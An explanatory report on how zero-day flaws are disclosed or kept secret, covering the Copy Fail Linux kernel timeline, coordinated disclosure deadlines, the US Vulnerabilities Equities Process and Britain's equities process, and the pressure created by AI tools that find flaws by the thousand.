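# Who decides what happens to zero-days found by AI: equities decisions and disclosure when private developers find flaws by the thousand

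## Zero-days, disclosure and the choice between reporting and keeping a flaw

A zero-day is a software vulnerability that is unknown to the people responsible for fixing it and so has no patch. The name refers to the number of days they have had to prepare. Criminals, spies and police forces use zero-days to get into phones, servers and networks, while security researchers look for them to get them fixed. Whoever finds one has to decide what to do with it. Some governments have written procedures for that decision, while private finders mostly follow voluntary customs called coordinated disclosure. Both systems developed when the finders were human and might spend weeks on a single serious flaw. In 2026 AI developers, the companies that build frontier AI models, began finding such flaws by the thousand.

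### One flaw from start to finish

Copy Fail is a flaw in the kernel, or core, of Linux, the open-source operating system that most servers run. In 2017 an optimisation to the kernel's cryptographic code introduced a logic error that let any ordinary user of a machine alter the in-memory copy of a trusted program and so take full control of the machine. The file on disk never changes, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), so a later inspection may find no trace. Most Linux distributions (the packaged versions that people install) released since 2017 contained the error. Nobody can say whether someone found it in those years and kept it secret.

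Techzine's *Linux distributions worldwide targeted by the Copy Fail exploit* reports that the security firm Theori found the Copy Fail flaw with an AI tool that scanned the kernel's cryptographic code in about an hour. Theori told the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026. Triage followed, to check whether the flaw was real, how severe it was and how soon it needed fixing. Developers committed a patch on 1 April. The details became public on 29 April along with a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner did not intend. Attacks were reported by 30 April.

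| Stage | Date for Copy Fail | Who knows | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2017 | Nobody, or an attacker who stays silent | Everyone who installs the software |
| Found and verified | By 23 March 2026 | The finder, and any earlier finder | Everyone running it |
| Reported | 23 March | The finder, the security team and the developers it brings in | Everyone running it |
| Patched | 1 April | Also anyone who reads the public code change and understands it | Everyone on an older version, which at first is nearly everyone |
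| Made public | 29 April | Everyone, attackers included | Everyone without the patch, whether or not their supplier offers one |
| Patch installed | Machine by machine | Everyone | The machines still without it |

The four weeks between patch and publication helped less than they should have, because only the newest kernels had the fix. On the day Copy Fail became public, James (2026) pointed out in *CVE-2026-31431* that older kernels, from version 4.14 up to 6.18, still had none. Those were the kernels people ran, and UCLA's list of confirmed vulnerable versions includes Ubuntu, Red Hat, SUSE and Amazon Linux systems. The suggested workaround, switching off the faulty module, failed on some enterprise kernels that had it built in.

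The kernel's security team had not warned the distributors, and it never does. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer who signs as Greg KH (2026), explained that the team's job ends once a fix reaches the main version of the code, and that it makes no announcements. Asked whether Theori's report had come with an exploit, he said he could not remember, as that was "months and hundreds, if not thousands, of reports ago".

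Warning suppliers first helps, but it does not close the last gap in the table. On 29 November 2025 the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in React, a widely used library for building web pages, that let a stranger run code on a server. The flaw was confirmed the next day, a fix and private warnings to hosting companies followed on 1 December, and the flaw was made public on 3 December (React, 2025). That is about as fast as the process gets, but Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* records attempted break-ins within hours of publication. Nine days after the fix, ThaiCERT's *React2Shell Vulnerability Crisis Escalates* (2025) reported more than 165,000 internet addresses at risk, with over half still unpatched, and more than 50 compromised organisations. A flaw in this state is called an N-day: it is public or patched, but still present on systems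 that nobody has updated. Willis (2025) of Google wrote that, for the person using a device, a flaw is fixed only once the update is installed.

### What a finder can do

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports between finders and vendors since 1988. Its manual, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, starts with the easily overlooked option of doing nothing, since the finder may be busy or the product may have reached the end of its life.

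A finder who does act can report the flaw to the vendor or a coordinator, publish it to everyone at once, sell it, keep it in reserve, or use it. Vendors buy reports through bug bounties, which pay for each valid flaw, while brokers and government suppliers buy exploits for use. These brokers and suppliers pay for secrecy as much as for code, because an exploit loses much of its value once the vendor ships a patch. Using a flaw on someone else's machine is usually a crime for a private person, but an intelligence agency may have legal authority to do it.

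Reporting a flaw also carries a risk, because the resulting patch can show attackers how to exploit it. Anyone can compare the program before and after the change. If the new version checks the length of an incoming message and the old one did not, an attacker knows to send the old one a message that is too long. The comparison also works on compiled programs, though it takes more work. Google Project Zero (2019), the FAQ of Google's vulnerability research team, treats a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to public disclosure, even when nobody has labelled it as a security fix. Attackers have good reason to study patches closely, while most defenders lack the resources to do so.

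Within days of Copy Fail, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim saw that the first fixes were insufficient and posted a further patch in public, but explained its significance only to a closed list of Linux security engineers. This was an embargo, a period in which only the finder, the maker and those they choose to tell know about a flaw. It ended when an outsider read the patch, worked out what it was for and said so. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2026) gave the same code change to three AI models, and all three identified it as a security fix. When he gave them only the altered lines, without the explanatory text, one model answered that it was certainly a security fix, one that it probably was and one that it probably was not. He ran each test once and had no control group, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that reading every patch as it appears, once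 too tedious for most attackers, is becoming practical.

### Coordinated disclosure before AI finders

The customs for private finders grew out of a dispute over full disclosure, which means immediately publishing everything the finder knows, whether or not a patch exists. Supporters had seen vendors fail to act on private reports and argued that only publicity made them respond. Opponents replied that publishing before a fix was available exposed users to attack, so the vendor should set the timetable.

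CERT/CC (2000) took a middle course when it told Bugtraq, a mailing list for security researchers, that from 9 October 2000 it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after they were reported to it, whether or not a patch existed. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that secrecy does not last, because flaws come out anyway, and that finders who see no orderly route to publication often publish to force the vendor to act. It also argues that a much shorter deadline would not help, since large organisations already struggle to meet the 45-day one. CERT/CC shortens the period when attackers are already using a flaw and lengthens it when the repair means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

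Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the product's maker and publishing it after a fix or an agreed deadline. People used to call this "responsible" disclosure, but CERT/CC dropped the word, explaining in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* that it was vague and drew attention to who was good or bad.

Google's Project Zero made 90 days the usual disclosure deadline. For over a decade before the team existed, its researchers had let vendors choose the date; many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Google (2015) extended the team's 90-day rule to the whole company and called it middle-of-the-road compared with CERT/CC's 45 days, Yahoo's 90 and the Zero Day Initiative's 120. (The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors.) Google also added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch. ITPro's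 *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* reported that in 2020 the team began waiting the full 90 days by default, even when a fix came early, to give vendors time to repair incomplete fixes. From 2021 it allowed a further 30 days for users to install the patch. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the team publishes the details on day 77 if the vendor patches on day 47, and on day 90 if the vendor misses the deadline without a grace period. The deadline for flaws already under attack is seven days.

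By July 2025, Google Project Zero had published 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch, so vendors had fixed 95.5% in time. Of the 1,927 flaws reported since the 14-day grace period began, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. The team extended its deadlines only ten times. The longest extension on its list, at 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, which are flaws in processor design.

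I would not read those percentages as proof that 90 days suits everyone.

They describe a small team of experts who sent fewer than 200 reports a year, each with a detailed technical description and often a suggested patch, largely to vendors with staff to deal with them. The team's case for publishing unpatched flaws also depends on exploits being hard to write. The team argues that a typical report covers one flaw in a longer chain, and that anyone able to build the rest of the chain could have managed without the report. It concedes that this argument doesn't apply to logic bugs that need little further work to exploit. Copy Fail was a logic bug with a ready-to-run exploit.

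Bug bounties and CVE identifiers completed the system. Bounties gave finders a legal buyer, and the economist Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, counts about 7,200 outside people and teams credited with at least one flaw in 2024. CVE identifiers gave each flaw a public number, so that a vendor, a scanner and a hospital's IT department could all refer to it in the same way. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program issue the numbers. Large vendors issue their own, and a finder whose vendor does not respond can get one from an independent issuer and publish anyway. Copy Fail got its number on 22 April, three weeks after the patch. Until then, administrators had no CVE entry from which to learn that this code change, among thousands, was urgent.

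Coordination gets harder when several vendors share one flaw. Modern software is largely assembled from other people's components, so a fix has to pass from a component's maker to every product that includes it, and the slowest vendor's customers remain exposed after the others publish. The React flaw affected at least six other frameworks and tools. One of them, Next.js, issued its own CVE for the same problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *React.js Hit by Maximum-Severity 'React2Shell' Vulnerability*, although CVE numbers are meant to prevent such duplication.

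Organizations that handle vulnerability reports do not always tell everyone affected before publication. Google Project Zero declines by default to share reports with third parties, because it has seen wider embargoes bring leaks, slower patches and arguments over who gets included. CERT/CC shares more freely, and may tell vendors (even unaffected ones), outside experts, critical infrastructure sites at risk and its own sponsors before publication. Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in the original edition of the CERT guide that the US Defense Department funded the institute that houses CERT/CC. A report that a finder sends to get a flaw fixed could therefore reach a government that has other uses for it.

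### Government holders and private finders

Those other uses give rise to equities decisions, which are choices between reporting a vulnerability for repair and keeping it secret for intelligence, police or military use. "Equities" are the stakes that different parts of a government have in the outcome. Keeping the flaw, known as retention, preserves a way into the systems of foreign targets, but it also leaves every hospital and ministry at home that runs the same software vulnerable. In the United States, an interagency procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) governs the choice.

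Procedures of this kind bind the agencies that hold a flaw, but not private finders, who are bound only by ordinary law, contracts and any policy they have adopted. Computer-crime law restricts how they may test other people's systems. A contract may restrict whom they tell, and CERT/CC advises checking for a non-disclosure agreement before reporting anything. The customs of coordinated disclosure have no legal force by themselves, and CERT/CC expressly claims no authority for its guide. In the United States, no general law requires a private finder to report a flaw to anyone.

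European legislators have put their main duties on manufacturers. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* lists the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires makers of connected products to have a coordinated disclosure policy by December 2027, and a 2016 French law that protects good-faith finders who report only to the national cybersecurity agency. Neither law requires finders to report flaws. China's rules are stricter. Mosk explains that since 2021 they have barred researchers from publishing details of a flaw before a fix is available and from sharing them with overseas organisations other than the vendor.

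Suppose a US intelligence agency and an American AI developer independently find the same flaw in a router. The agency has to follow the government's procedure, subject to any exceptions in it. The developer can tell the router's maker immediately, hold the flaw for a year or offer it to the agency. If the agency decides to keep the flaw secret, that decision does not bind the developer. If the developer gives the flaw to the agency, the agency's rules cover what the agency does with it, and the developer can still report it to the router's maker unless it has signed an agreement not to.

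This mattered less when private finders worked at human speed. Anthropic reported that partners using its Mythos model identified more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, a figure Mosk cites. That is nearly five times Project Zero's total over eleven years, and most of the flaws were still undisclosed at the time. It remains open whether arrangements designed for a small number of expert reports can handle thousands of findings, who should decide what happens to each one, and what happens when a developer has found a flaw that an agency wants kept open.

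## The US equities process from 2008 to 2025

American agencies have exploited software flaws since at least the 1990s, but until 2010 they had no common procedure for deciding which ones to report. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government systems, left the decision to its director. Healey (2016), in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, explains that this arrangement mattered little while rivals such as the Soviet Union used their own communications technology. The internet put spies, their targets and American companies on much the same equipment, so keeping a flaw secret now left Americans exposed too.

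In January 2008 President George W. Bush ordered several departments to write a joint plan for using offensive capabilities to defend US systems. *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure* (Schwartz and Knake, 2016) traces the VEP to that plan, which noted that a single flaw could matter to both the government's offensive and defensive work and recommended a process for weighing the two. Schwartz and Knake had both worked on cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council. A working group under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, wrote the VEP policy, dated 16 February 2010.

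### A policy that agencies did not follow

The text became public only in 2015, with heavy redactions, as the U.S. government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities*. It applied to flaws that the U.S. government (USG) or its contractors had discovered and to flaws "disclosed to the USG by the private sector or foreign allies". To qualify, a flaw had to be "both newly discovered and not publicly known". Agencies could not tell anyone outside government about it until the process was complete. Read literally, the text meant that a company that reported a flaw to an agency to get it fixed could set off a debate about whether to keep the flaw secret.

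The NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, served as the secretariat and had to stay neutral even where the NSA had a stake. It passed each submission to the other agencies by the end of the next working day. Technical experts then tried to agree on a recommendation, and an Equities Review Board of senior officials made the decision, by majority vote if necessary. A losing agency could appeal, but who heard the appeal is redacted. The policy exempted flaws found before it took effect, and Healey adds that nobody had to review a flaw again once the board had decided to keep it secret.

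For about three years the agencies did little of this. A former National Security Council staff member told Healey that the process was inactive while the NSA continued its own reviews. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, similarly says in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that the NSA followed the policy internally, but its decisions did not reach the National Security Council.

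Edward Snowden's leak of NSA documents in 2013 put pressure on the White House to act. That December a review group appointed by Obama recommended that National Security Council staff run an interagency process for zero-days. It wanted the government to get them patched quickly and to use one only in rare cases, briefly, for high-priority intelligence. In January 2014, two months before the public learned of the change, Obama made disclosure the default, and the decision whether to disclose a flaw moved from the NSA to a board that Daniel chaired.

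### Heartbleed and Daniel's nine questions

In April 2014, researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the web's secure traffic. The flaw had been in the code since 2012. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years and had used it to gather intelligence. In response, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied the report, said the government had learned of Heartbleed when everyone else did, and revealed that the government had a formal process "biased toward responsibly disclosing" such flaws.

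On 28 April Daniel (2014), in *Heartbleed*, published the questions he asked whenever an agency proposed to withhold a flaw:

1. How far do core internet infrastructure, other critical infrastructure, the US economy and national security systems rely on the vulnerable system?
2. Does the flaw impose significant risk if nobody patches it?
3. How much harm could a hostile state or criminal group do with it?
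4. Would the government know if someone else were exploiting it?
5. How badly does the government need the intelligence it expects to get?
6. Could it get that intelligence another way?
7. Could it use the flaw for a short time and then disclose it?
8. How likely is someone else to discover it?
9. Can anyone patch the flaw or otherwise reduce the danger?

Daniel wrote that there were "no hard and fast rules", and the list's nine questions have no weights, so two officials could answer them all identically and still disagree about what to do. Goldsmith (2014), in *Thoughts on White House Statement on Cyber Vulnerabilities*, called the statement admirable but thought it implied a policy weaker than the review group had recommended. The questions also cover whether someone else might discover a flaw but not whether someone might steal it from the government, an omission that soon mattered.

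The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked for the underlying records on 6 May 2014 and sued the ODNI and the NSA on 1 July. At first the government blacked out every reference to offensive use, arguing that even admitting to it would damage national security. It gave up that position in January 2016, when it released a much fuller version of the 2010 policy. In March a federal court upheld the remaining redactions, according to the Justice Department's *Elec. Frontier Found. v. NSA* (2016). Through the lawsuit, outsiders learned the rules for submission, voting and appeal, but not whether the process had improved. EFF noted that none of the documents in an earlier batch appeared to be newer than 2010, so outsiders had only officials' word that the process had been "reinvigorated" in 2014.

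### From the Shadow Brokers to WannaCry

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published fifteen exploits that almost certainly came from the NSA. Several used zero-days in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. The exploits dated from 2013, before the White House took over decisions about whether to disclose such flaws. Healey concluded that the NSA almost certainly should have told the manufacturers about the flaws, although keeping them secret probably broke no rule.

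According to press reports cited by Healey, the NSA had known for three years that its tools were compromised. It tuned its sensors to spot anyone else using them, detected nothing and did not warn Cisco. Healey suggests that this may have been a risk plan working as intended. If so, the plan worked only until the thieves chose to publish the tools, because monitoring for attacks left Cisco's firewalls unpatched.

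The group's next major release did far more damage. On 14 April 2017 it published EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing that let an attacker run code on another machine over a network without any action by its user. Microsoft had issued a patch for supported versions of Windows on 14 March. Former officials told the Washington Post that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. On 12 May WannaCry, a self-spreading program that encrypts files and demands a ransom, used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England. NotPetya, another self-spreading program, used the same exploit in June.

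By then the flaw was an N-day, and the NSA's defenders could fairly say that victims had had two months to update. But an early report would have given users years instead of weeks to install the patch while no stolen NSA exploit was in circulation. If the five-year figure is right, the NSA acquired the flaw either before the 2010 policy, which would have exempted it, or while the interagency process was dormant. Either way, the board would not have weighed the risk to hospitals at the start, and no public evidence shows that it did so later.

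### The November 2017 charter, step by step

On 15 November 2017 the White House published a new policy, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, usually called the VEP charter. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Processes* links the release to allegations that major attacks had exploited flaws the government withheld.

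The process applies when the government "obtains knowledge of newly discovered and not publicly known vulnerabilities" in information systems. The charter's stated priority is to protect the public's interest in cybersecurity by disclosing flaws, unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using one for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. It adds that disclosure is in the national interest in the "vast majority of cases". This wording puts the burden on the agency that wants to keep a flaw secret, but the charter does not define how strong an interest must be to override the public's.

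| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the flaw, the products affected and a recommendation to disclose or keep it | The agency that learned of it | As soon as practicable |
| Notify the other agencies | The NSA, as secretariat | One business day |
| Claim a stake, and agree or object | Any agency affected | Five business days |
| Try to settle an objection | Experts from the agencies concerned, with the secretariat | Seven business days |
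| Decide, by consensus or failing that by vote | The Equities Review Board | Monthly meetings, or sooner if urgent |
| Contest the board's preliminary decision | An agency with a stake | Before the decision becomes final |
| Tell the vendor, if the decision is to disclose | Normally the submitting agency | Seven business days, where possible |
| Reconsider a retained flaw | The board | Every year |
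| Reconsider a retained flaw that others are exploiting | The board | One business day |

A disputed flaw can therefore spend 13 business days in preliminary stages before it reaches a board that normally meets once a month. The React flaw of 2025 went from private report to released patch in four days. The charter lets the board move faster in an emergency, but the ordinary timetable suits a small number of flaws that each merit discussion by senior officials.

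Ten bodies sit on the board: the Office of Management and Budget, the ODNI, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA and the military's Cyber Command take part through Defense, and the FBI through Justice. Software makers and the public have no seat. Healey had sorted the agencies into those that exploit flaws and those that mainly defend against them. By that sorting, each group has four seats, and State and the budget office belong to neither, though Homeland Security has mixed interests because it includes police agencies.

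The White House cybersecurity coordinator directs the process, and an agency that contests a decision appeals through the National Security Council. The NSA remains the secretariat, which circulates submissions and keeps records but has no extra vote.

An annex expands Daniel's nine questions into four groups. The defensive questions cover how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find and exploit the flaw, how much damage they could do, and what share of systems would stay unpatched long after a fix came out. A second group covers the flaw's value for intelligence, police work or military operations, and whether the agencies have alternatives. The other two cover the harm to relations with industry and with foreign partners if the government's knowledge of the flaw came out. The annex still assigns no weights to the questions. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security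 strategist, told Zero Day that even vendors struggle to judge such risks, because they cannot trace every medical device or banking machine that contains their code.

The board can also choose an option between full disclosure and full secrecy. It can inform only selected organisations, limit how agencies use a flaw, or alert the vendor by "indirect means", a phrase the charter does not define.

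The most important change from the 2010 policy is the yearly review. Previously, an agency could keep a flaw indefinitely after one decision. Schwartz and Knake had asked for periodic review. They also argued that the government should start looking for a replacement as soon as it decided to keep a flaw, so that it could give up the original sooner, though they acknowledged that this would be expensive.

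### What the charter leaves out

Paragraph 5.4 says that the decision to disclose or keep a flaw "could be subject to restrictions by partner agreements and sensitive operations". A classified annex gives the details. An agency that uses the exception keeps its own record of the flaw and reports it to the board's chair. The other members learn how many flaws each agency has exempted.

Zero Day takes this to mean that flaws escape review altogether if an agency buys them under a non-disclosure agreement or receives them from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. The charter's public wording, "could be subject to restrictions", is looser. It might mean only that the board still reviews these flaws but an agreement narrows what it can decide. Congress, however, has adopted the stronger reading, and the U.S. Code refers to flaws "excluded from review" under that same paragraph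 of the charter.

The FBI had already used such an agreement in 2016, when it paid for a way to unlock an iPhone belonging to one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. FCW's *Ex-White House officials call for reform of zero-day disclosures* (2016) reports that the FBI chose not to submit the method to the VEP. According to Healey, the FBI had bought the use of a tool but not the rights to the flaw behind it, and its contract barred it from finding out more. The FBI's director said that buying only the use of the tool was cheaper. Officials then reasoned that they knew too little about the flaw for a review to be useful. Under such a contract, an agency could exploit a serious flaw for as long as it worked without ever being able to tell the manufacturer.

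Schwartz and Knake wanted to ban non-disclosure agreements with researchers and resellers, so that agencies would always buy the right to disclose. They also argued that a seller free to resell a flaw might sell it to a hostile state. Such a ban would raise prices, because sellers would want compensation for giving up every other customer, and the charter did not include it.

The VEP charter exempts flaws that come from security researchers or from the investigation of an attack when the intention is to disclose them rapidly. Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch* likewise separates the VEP from the coordinated disclosure programmes through which agencies accept reports from outsiders. The exemption protects finders who want a flaw fixed, because no board can hold up the report while it debates the flaw's intelligence value. However, it applies only if the receiving agency intends to disclose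 the flaw rapidly.

The 2010 policy expressly covered flaws that the private sector disclosed to the government. The charter's opening statement of purpose has no such phrase. Under that statement, the process applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw, but the priority on disclosure concerns "vulnerabilities discovered by the USG". If a company reports a flaw to an agency without asking for rapid disclosure, the first phrase appears to bring the flaw into the process, while the second leaves room to argue that the presumption in favour of disclosure does not apply. If the company attaches a confidentiality agreement, paragraph 5.4 may also exclude the flaw from review.

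### What the published figures count

In autumn 2015 the NSA announced that it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws it found in products that had "gone through our internal review process" and were "made or used in the United States". It said the remaining 9% were flaws that vendors had fixed before it notified them or that it had withheld for national security reasons.

The percentage covers only the NSA's own reviews, which for much of the period meant the internal process that had displaced the VEP. It excludes flaws in products neither made nor used in the United States, as well as flaws held by the FBI or the CIA. It also gives every flaw equal weight, so an agency could disclose nine minor flaws, keep one that gives access to most of the world's phones, and still report that it had disclosed 90%.

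Healey estimated with moderate confidence that the government kept dozens of flaws a year before 2014. For 2014 to 2016, he estimated single digits a year with high confidence, based partly on a leak that the White House had reviewed about 100 flaws in one year and kept about two. He thought the total stock was probably in the dozens, rather than the thousands that some experts assumed. These estimates cover only products that the United States or its allies use. The pre-2014 estimate also assumes that the NSA's 91% figure is roughly right, so it cannot be used to check that figure.

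In December 2019, Congress required the ODNI to give the intelligence committees a classified annual report with the number of flaws submitted to the VEP, the number disclosed, and the number excluded under paragraph 5.4, by category. An unclassified appendix must state how many flaws the government disclosed and how many of those it knows vendors patched. A 2022 amendment required the ODNI to publish the appendix. A separate provision, the U.S. Code's *Annual reports on certain cyber vulnerabilities procured by intelligence community*, requires reports through 2026 on flaws that intelligence agencies buy.

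In January 2025, Senator Ron Wyden's office released the first appendix to become public. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* confirms the reported total of 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were first-time submissions and ten were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The number patched "is unknown", because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

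That last answer seems inconsistent with the charter, under which the agency that discloses a flaw should follow up with the vendor and tell the secretariat if the vendor does not act. Either agencies are not following up, or nobody passes the results to the office that has to report them. On this evidence, the government cannot say how often disclosure achieves its purpose of getting flaws fixed.

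The board had kept each of the ten reconsidered flaws at least once, so the yearly review sometimes changes the outcome. The appendix does not include the reasons for the change or how long the government had held the flaws. If agencies disclosed them because other attackers had found them, that would be evidence about how long a secret flaw stays secret, which researchers have tried to measure by other means.

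The appendix does not say how many flaws the government kept, and that number cannot be calculated from the 39 it disclosed. The 29 disclosed first-time submissions would imply about three retained flaws out of 32 if the board disclosed 91% of such submissions, or 29 out of 58 if it disclosed half. Neither estimate would include flaws outside the process. At the time of Zero Day's report, the ODNI had published none of the other appendices it was supposed to have produced for years back to 2018.

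Even so, a process that disclosed 39 flaws in a year would face a very different task if agencies began submitting 10,000 a month, as many as Anthropic's partners reported in one month.

### Secrecy, the NSA and the missing statute

Officials defended the secrecy by arguing that a public list of retained flaws would destroy their value. Schwartz and Knake accepted this argument for individual decisions but not for totals, which don't reveal how an agency found a particular flaw. Their proposed report would have given the numbers of flaws discovered, disclosed and retained, and the average time before disclosure. The government has published only the number disclosed, for a single year. An aide to Wyden told Zero Day that the public also cannot see how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones, or how many decisions depend on an appeal.

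Rob Joyce, Daniel's successor as coordinator, defended both the charter and the practice of keeping some flaws secret. On the White House website, he argued that the government needs some capability against "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise go undiscovered. Threatpost quotes his claim that no other country had a process as "advanced, meticulous, and transparent". A year earlier, Healey had found no other country that had disclosed as much. The comparison is fair for 2017, but a country could come out ahead without being very transparent.

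Schwartz and Knake wanted the secretariat moved from the NSA to the Department of Homeland Security, if only to remove the appearance of a conflict of interest. They conceded that the NSA's defensive directorate had been a strong voice for security, but in 2016 the agency decided to merge that directorate with its signals intelligence arm. The charter left the secretariat at the NSA and relied on the White House chair and the other agencies' votes to balance the NSA's influence. Daniel (2026) recalls in *After the Flood*, written with Healey, that even the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous.

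Some former intelligence officials and security specialists thought the VEP gave away too much. Dave Aitel and Matt Tait argued that there was no clear evidence that Russian or Chinese agencies relied on the same zero-days as the United States, so disclosure deprived American spies of a source of intelligence without weakening anyone else. Chris Inglis, a former NSA deputy director, said in a reply relayed by Healey that the process existed to check the NSA's power against other priorities, and that the agency's staff were "not the smartest guys on the planet". The two sides disagree partly about how often different parties find the same flaw. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued that governments should decide how and when to disclose a flaw, not whether to.

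The VEP also had no basis in statute. Schwartz and Knake described the 2010 document as an agreement among agencies, with few consequences for an agency that didn't take part, and called for a public executive order. On 17 May 2017, five days after WannaCry, a bipartisan group of senators led by Brian Schatz and Ron Johnson introduced the PATCH Act. The bill would have written the review board into law, made the Secretary of Homeland Security its chair, and required regular reports to Congress with a public unclassified version. It would not have required disclosure of any particular flaw. Neither chamber voted on it, and the charter was issued six months later as executive policy. Willcockson, in *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, later proposed a legal regime for agencies' disclosures, but Congress has legislated only on reporting.

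The charter has therefore always depended on the administration in office. In May 2018 the White House abolished the post of coordinator, who directed the process, and the job fell to whoever counted as an "equivalent successor". In early 2025 Healey told Zero Day that the Trump administration, which had promised more offensive hacking, could easily reverse the default, so that agencies kept flaws unless someone gave a reason to disclose them. This would not need a vote in Congress. If an intelligence agency significantly changes how it decides which flaws to submit, the law requires it only to tell the intelligence committees within 30 days.

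## British, Chinese and European rules on unpatched flaws, 2018 to 2026

The American process governs flaws that agencies have learned about. Britain has a similar process, but someone from its cyber-defence agency usually chairs it. China and the European Union instead require companies to tell the state about flaws in their own products. In China the duty applies even if no one has attacked the product, while the EU rule covers only flaws that attackers are already using.

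### Britain's equities process

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, published its Equities Process on 29 November 2018, a year after the White House released the VEP charter. It made the announcement, *GCHQ and the NCSC publish the UK Equities Process*, with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), its arm that helps British organisations defend themselves. The agencies acknowledged that they do not disclose every flaw they find, because keeping one secret sometimes serves national security better.

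The process begins when an analyst at GCHQ or elsewhere in government finds a flaw. IPCO, the office of the commissioner who oversees British agencies' use of covert powers, describes the next steps in its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*. An Equities Technical Panel of specialists from the intelligence agencies examines the flaw. An Equity Board brings in other departments as required. It is led by a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, who answers to the NCSC's chief executive. The chief executive also chairs an Equities Oversight Committee, which checks that the process works and can take cases the board refers to it. In exceptional cases, the chief executive may refer a decision to GCHQ's director and, if required, to the Foreign Secretary, according to the GCHQ text quoted in SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*.

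Officials always start from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. To keep a flaw secret, they need what IPCO calls a "clear and overriding national security benefit". They consider whether anyone can reduce the danger without disclosing the flaw, how much intelligence it would yield, and how much risk secrecy poses to Britain and its allies. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that they review each decision within twelve months. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, also gave a reason for secrecy unrelated to spying, that disclosure could sometimes make a product's users less safe. This could happen if a flaw has no practical fix.

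The NCSC leads the British process, which answers one criticism of the American one, where the NSA runs the secretariat. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, and its chief executive at the time, Ciaran Martin, was also a GCHQ director. Levy argued that separating them would make things worse, because the intelligence agencies would keep looking for flaws and the NCSC would see fewer of them. This is plausible, but it depends on the agencies being unwilling to share flaws with an outside body, and a law could require them to share. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, welcomed the presumption of disclosure but objected that nearly all the decision-makers came from the intelligence community. It wanted seats for industry and non-governmental organisations.

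SecurityWeek reports that the British and American processes also exempt flaws shared by the other country. If the NSA passes a flaw to GCHQ, no British board has to consider the risk to British hospitals that run the software. The Americans will have made the only decision, and if they exempted the flaw under paragraph 5.4 of their charter, possibly nobody will have weighed the public risk.

### What British oversight has found

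Britain, unlike the United States, has an outside inspector that publishes findings, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). Its inspectors visited GCHQ twice in 2019, observed a board meeting and recommended changes. SecurityWeek had predicted when the equities process became public that IPCO could play no active part, because the law forbids it to jeopardise intelligence operations. IPCO found that GCHQ made careful, evidence-based decisions on individual flaws, but questioned how far it was assessing their aggregate risk over time. Each flaw might be worth keeping on its own, but a stock of fifty leaves the country more exposed than any single decision would suggest. IPCO also pressed GCHQ to keep the Foreign Secretary better informed about the process, and expected the minister to receive a first annual report.

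IPCO at first reviewed GCHQ's process by agreement. In December 2022 the UK government's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner (Oversight Functions) Regulations 2022* legally required the commissioner to keep the process under review, "including by way of audit, inspection and investigation". The regulations do not give the commissioner a veto over individual decisions.

IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2022* judged that the process was working effectively and that the reasons for decisions were well recorded, but it raised a gap in coverage. GCHQ runs the process for the whole of government, and IPCO asked how GCHQ made sure that flaws found or bought by other public authorities entered the process. The same difficulty arises when a police force buys a phone-hacking tool, as it did with the FBI in the San Bernardino case.

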